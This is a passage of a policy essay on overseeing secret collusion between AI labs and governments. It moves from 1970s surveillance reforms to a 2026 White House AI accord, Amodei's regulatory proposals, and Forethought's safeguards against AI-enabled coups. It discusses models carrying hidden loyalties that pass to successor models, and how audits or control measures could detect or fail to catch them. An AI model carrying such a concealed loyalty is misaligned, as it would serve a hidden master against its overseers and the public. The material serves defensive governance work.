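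### The reforms of the 1970s

After the Church Committee exposed SHAMROCK and other abuses, the Senate set up a permanent committee to oversee the intelligence agencies in 1976, and the House did the same in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required agencies to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. The chief justice picks the court's members from among sitting federal judges, so the president cannot choose or dismiss them. Under the act, phone companies could ask for a court order before they helped, or for a written certification, normally from the attorney general, that the law did not require one.

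No inquiry has found another program like SHAMROCK in the two decades that followed, but the reforms left gaps. From 1992 to 2013, the Drug Enforcement Administration used its own subpoenas to collect phone companies' records of calls from the United States to as many as 116 countries, without asking a judge. By the end of 2012, the surveillance court had approved more than 33,000 applications and refused only about a dozen. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied to critics in 2013 that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in about 24% of applications over a recent three-month period.

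After September 2001, President George W. Bush bypassed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, claiming that the Constitution let him order surveillance without its approval. The court's judges can review only what officials bring them, and at first officials did not submit this programme for review. They told the presiding judge that it existed but did not tell the other ten judges. They also briefed a few leaders in Congress, who could not consult their staff about it.

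The first effective resistance came from inside the executive branch. In March 2004, Justice Department lawyers concluded that part of the programme had no adequate legal basis, and the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to approve it. President Bush renewed the programme anyway, with the White House counsel signing in Comey's place. Bush gave way when Comey, the FBI director and other officials prepared to resign. The part they objected to, bulk collection of data about internet messages, stopped for a few months until the surveillance court authorised it. The Senate Intelligence Committee later reported that the letters to the phone companies had cited the attorney general's view that the programme was lawful, except for one that cited the White House counsel's. No company is known to have pulled out because of the change.

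After newspapers exposed the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme, the Bush administration brought the parts still running without court approval under Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court orders in 2006 and 2007, and Congress gave much of the programme a legal basis in 2008. In 2009, Reggie Walton, a judge on that court, found that the NSA had broken the court's rules on searching call records so often that a key safeguard had "never functioned effectively". He knew this only because the Justice Department had reported the violations. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden's leak, Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of call records and told the court to hear from independent lawyers in important new cases.

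The overseers created in the 1970s therefore did little until somebody threatened to resign or went to the press. They still mattered, because without the 1978 law the Justice Department's lawyers would have had a much weaker case against the president. For AI, the record suggests that a court or committee needs a way to learn about a secret programme other than from the officials who run it.

### The White House accord

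On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes its four layers:

- Internal controls: the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
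- Internal team: staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- External auditor: an independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- Board committee: independent directors oversee this work and receive the reports.

The accord is voluntary, though it mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

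The companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on dates for the checks. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. No deadline has been reported for the auditors to finish their work.

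Under the accord described in Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026), each lab appoints its own auditor. The lab would presumably also pay the auditor and could replace one that caused trouble. Financial auditors have more protection. A 2002 law requires independent directors of a listed American company to hire, pay and oversee its auditor, and requires the company to tell investors promptly if it changes auditors. The reported terms of the accord contain no similar rule.

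A board committee could protect the auditor, but Musk and Zuckerberg control enough votes to replace the directors on theirs. A committee at OpenAI or Anthropic might find it easier to resist the chief executive, who doesn't choose most of the directors.

The accord was also designed for a different problem, after several incidents in which models had hacked outside systems. Its reported terms don't require auditors to find out which officials have privileged access or what they use it for. An auditor checking that a model behaves as intended could look for a hidden loyalty, but only if the lab supplied the training data and agreed to the test.

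The government's side of the accord is no more independent. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, is a vice chair. In October, the task force told labs to report incidents and warned that failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The warning may make a careless lab more careful, but if a lab had made a secret bargain with the president, every member of the task force would have a reason not to look for it.

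### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Amodei proposed something much stronger on 30 November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible US law with five principles, which Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026) describes in more detail:

- Risk assessment: labs would assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, even if they never sell it.
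- Testing: government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models and could block a release or a training run.
- Embedded evaluators: outsiders would work inside labs with access similar to an employee's, as bank examiners do in large banks.
- Speed limit: a lab would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one.
- Pacing: an agency could hold back models whose capabilities had outrun their safeguards.

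Embedded evaluators are probably the most useful of these checks against collusion. An auditor who visits once a year sees what the company prepares, while someone who works there every day might notice that a few accounts use a model without logs. But Anthropic hosts its present evaluators by choice and could end the arrangement. A law could make it mandatory, though evaluators with access might still be lenient. Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve examiner at Goldman Sachs, said her superiors pressed her to soften a finding about the bank and then fired her in 2012. The Fed denied it, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. Evaluators would also need security clearances to see classified work, and officials decide who gets those.

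The speed limit could help against secret loyalties, which in Forethought's scenarios pass from one generation of models to the next. A wait would give auditors time to examine each model before it trained its successor. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. That would be too short if a thorough audit took six weeks.

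David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports his argument that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while the many small companies that customise models cannot. He has a point about costs, since if compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a lab earning $20 billion and 40% at a start-up earning $50 million.

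According to VandeHei and Allen, safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. This is a reason not to exempt small companies, but it doesn't address the worry that rules might ruin them. A better reply is that Amodei's principles apply to frontier models, so a law with a clear threshold could leave most start-ups alone. Amodei and Sacks also have interests at stake. Strict rules might protect Anthropic from newcomers, and Sacks's investment firm has backed many smaller technology companies.

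Even if Sacks is right, a public law covering every frontier lab would be regulatory capture rather than collusion, because it would be neither secret nor exclusive. Some critics of Anthropic think the industry already has too much influence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether AI companies should police themselves at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

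The president could block the plan with a veto. Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) notes that the administration prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so even if all 56 Democratic senators voted to override, they would need 11 Republicans to join them.

### Safeguards against a takeover

To guard against a coup, Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several companies and to make sure that no one person directs enough of it to seize power. A chief executive who secretly made their company's AI loyal to them would then control only some of the military's systems. The rest would help prevent a coup only if they acted against it. Using several suppliers gives less protection against an official who openly demands obedience, because the official can put the same demand in every contract, as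 Hegseth did with his "any lawful use" clause.

Forethought also recommends that labs share their models' capabilities with several independent parties, and that legislatures build technical expertise. If Congress and the courts got a new model when the NSA did, their staff could test what officials said about it. The June 2026 order on early access doesn't provide for this. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technical questions, but a new majority stopped funding it in 1995. Wider access makes theft more likely, so legislative staff might have to use the most dangerous models in a secure facility.

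Published rules for government AI could forbid officials from using it for partisan purposes. Publishing the rules would let an engineer or a judge recognise a violation. But a new president can revoke rules that a previous president issued. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recounts that President Biden's 2023 order, which required companies to share safety test results for their largest models, was revoked in January 2025.

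Forethought wants auditors to look for hidden loyalties in an AI model by examining its training data and code as well as the model itself. It also wants security that holds against a lab's own senior executives. For instance, a lab could require two people from different departments to approve any use of a model that lacks safeguards.

| Safeguard | Who could block or remove it | What would make that harder |
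|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers of military AI | The defence secretary | A law that ties funding to it |
| Equal access for Congress and courts | A lab's chief executive, or the leaders of Congress | Making access a condition of sales to the executive branch |
| Published rules for government AI | The president | A statute, and software that enforces the rules |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | A lab's chief executive | Auditors whom an outside body appoints |
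| Limits on executives' use of models | A lab's chief executive | Logs that somebody outside the company keeps |

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power, but argues that no single person can remove some of them, such as terms of service enforced by software. That is true while a company and the government are separate, but a chief executive and a president acting together could change both the software and the contract. Forethought also argues, more persuasively, that most leaders might never consider seizing power unless an easy opportunity appeared. Safeguards that make the first steps harder could therefore prevent a plot from forming, even if a determined pair could eventually remove them.

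### Dividing control of a central project

A single national AI project would make collusion easier, because company insiders and officials would work in the same organisation. Forethought advises governments to avoid one unless they need it to reduce other risks. Hastings-Woodhouse designs safeguards in case the United States centralises AI development, without taking a position on whether it should.

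The most important check Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for an AI project is a board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress. The project would need the board's approval to train a new model or give AI systems more permissions. Internal auditors would examine how the project managed risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Dissenting engineers could stay anonymous and have someone else argue their case, and the process would have to resolve their complaints, not just record them. The project would also plan how to respond to an internal power grab.

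This is a large improvement on the fictional Project Fortress, where executives sat on the council and supplied its advice. However, reports of dangerous capabilities would go only to the board, officials in the executive branch and two teams inside the project. If the project's leaders had captured the board, people outside the project and the executive branch might not hear about those capabilities. Sending the same reports to a congressional committee would reduce that risk.

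The United States tried something similar in 1946, when Congress put nuclear weapons and research under a five-member civilian commission and required it to keep a joint committee of both houses fully informed. The committee had real power over the programme. But overseers who specialise in one technology can become attached to it, even if nobody bribes them, and critics came to see the committee as a promoter of the nuclear industry. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, partly because it was both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

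### When the check becomes a lever

Critics of stronger AI regulation can point to the summer of 2026, when officials restricted AI models under few rules and with little transparency, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). An agency that could block training would have an even more valuable permission to exchange for favors. A president could let a friendly lab train its next model while delaying its competitors, and justify both decisions on safety grounds.

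Amodei seems aware of the danger, because he asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, according to Parekh. If the agency had to publish its criteria and give reasons, a lab it treated unfairly could go to court. But the lab it favoured would have no reason to complain, and judges often defer to officials on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case.

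Supporters of regulation reply that someone other than the president could appoint the overseers. American constitutional law limits this option. In 2020, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the head of the consumer finance agency from dismissal by the president. The comptroller general, who runs Congress's audit office, is better protected. The president picks that official, usually from a list that congressional leaders recommend, but only Congress can end the 15-year term early. For that reason, the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the comptroller general could not exercise executive power. An auditor like this could inspect a lab and report to Congress, but a court or an executive agency would have to order the lab to stop.

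Having several overseers also helps, provided they don't depend on the same source. If each of three overseers had a 30% chance of missing a collusive deal, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that all three would miss it would be 2.7%. If they all relied on one agency's briefing, that chance could be close to 30%. The congressional leaders who were told about the surveillance programme after 2001 all relied on one agency's briefings.

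States could provide separate scrutiny, because their attorneys general don't work for the president. Amodei wants a federal AI law to leave states free to impose stricter rules in most areas, according to Parekh. But in 2006, when officials in New Jersey and several other states tried to investigate phone companies' help to the NSA, the Justice Department sued to stop them. Congress barred states from such investigations in 2008. State officials might therefore be able to examine a lab's ordinary business but not its work for an intelligence agency.

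More overseers also mean more delay, and more people who could demand something in return for their approval. If four bodies could each veto a model, and each independently blocked 5% of safe models, together they would block about 19%. It may be better to let many bodies inspect a lab but let only one or two block its models, with a right to appeal to a court.
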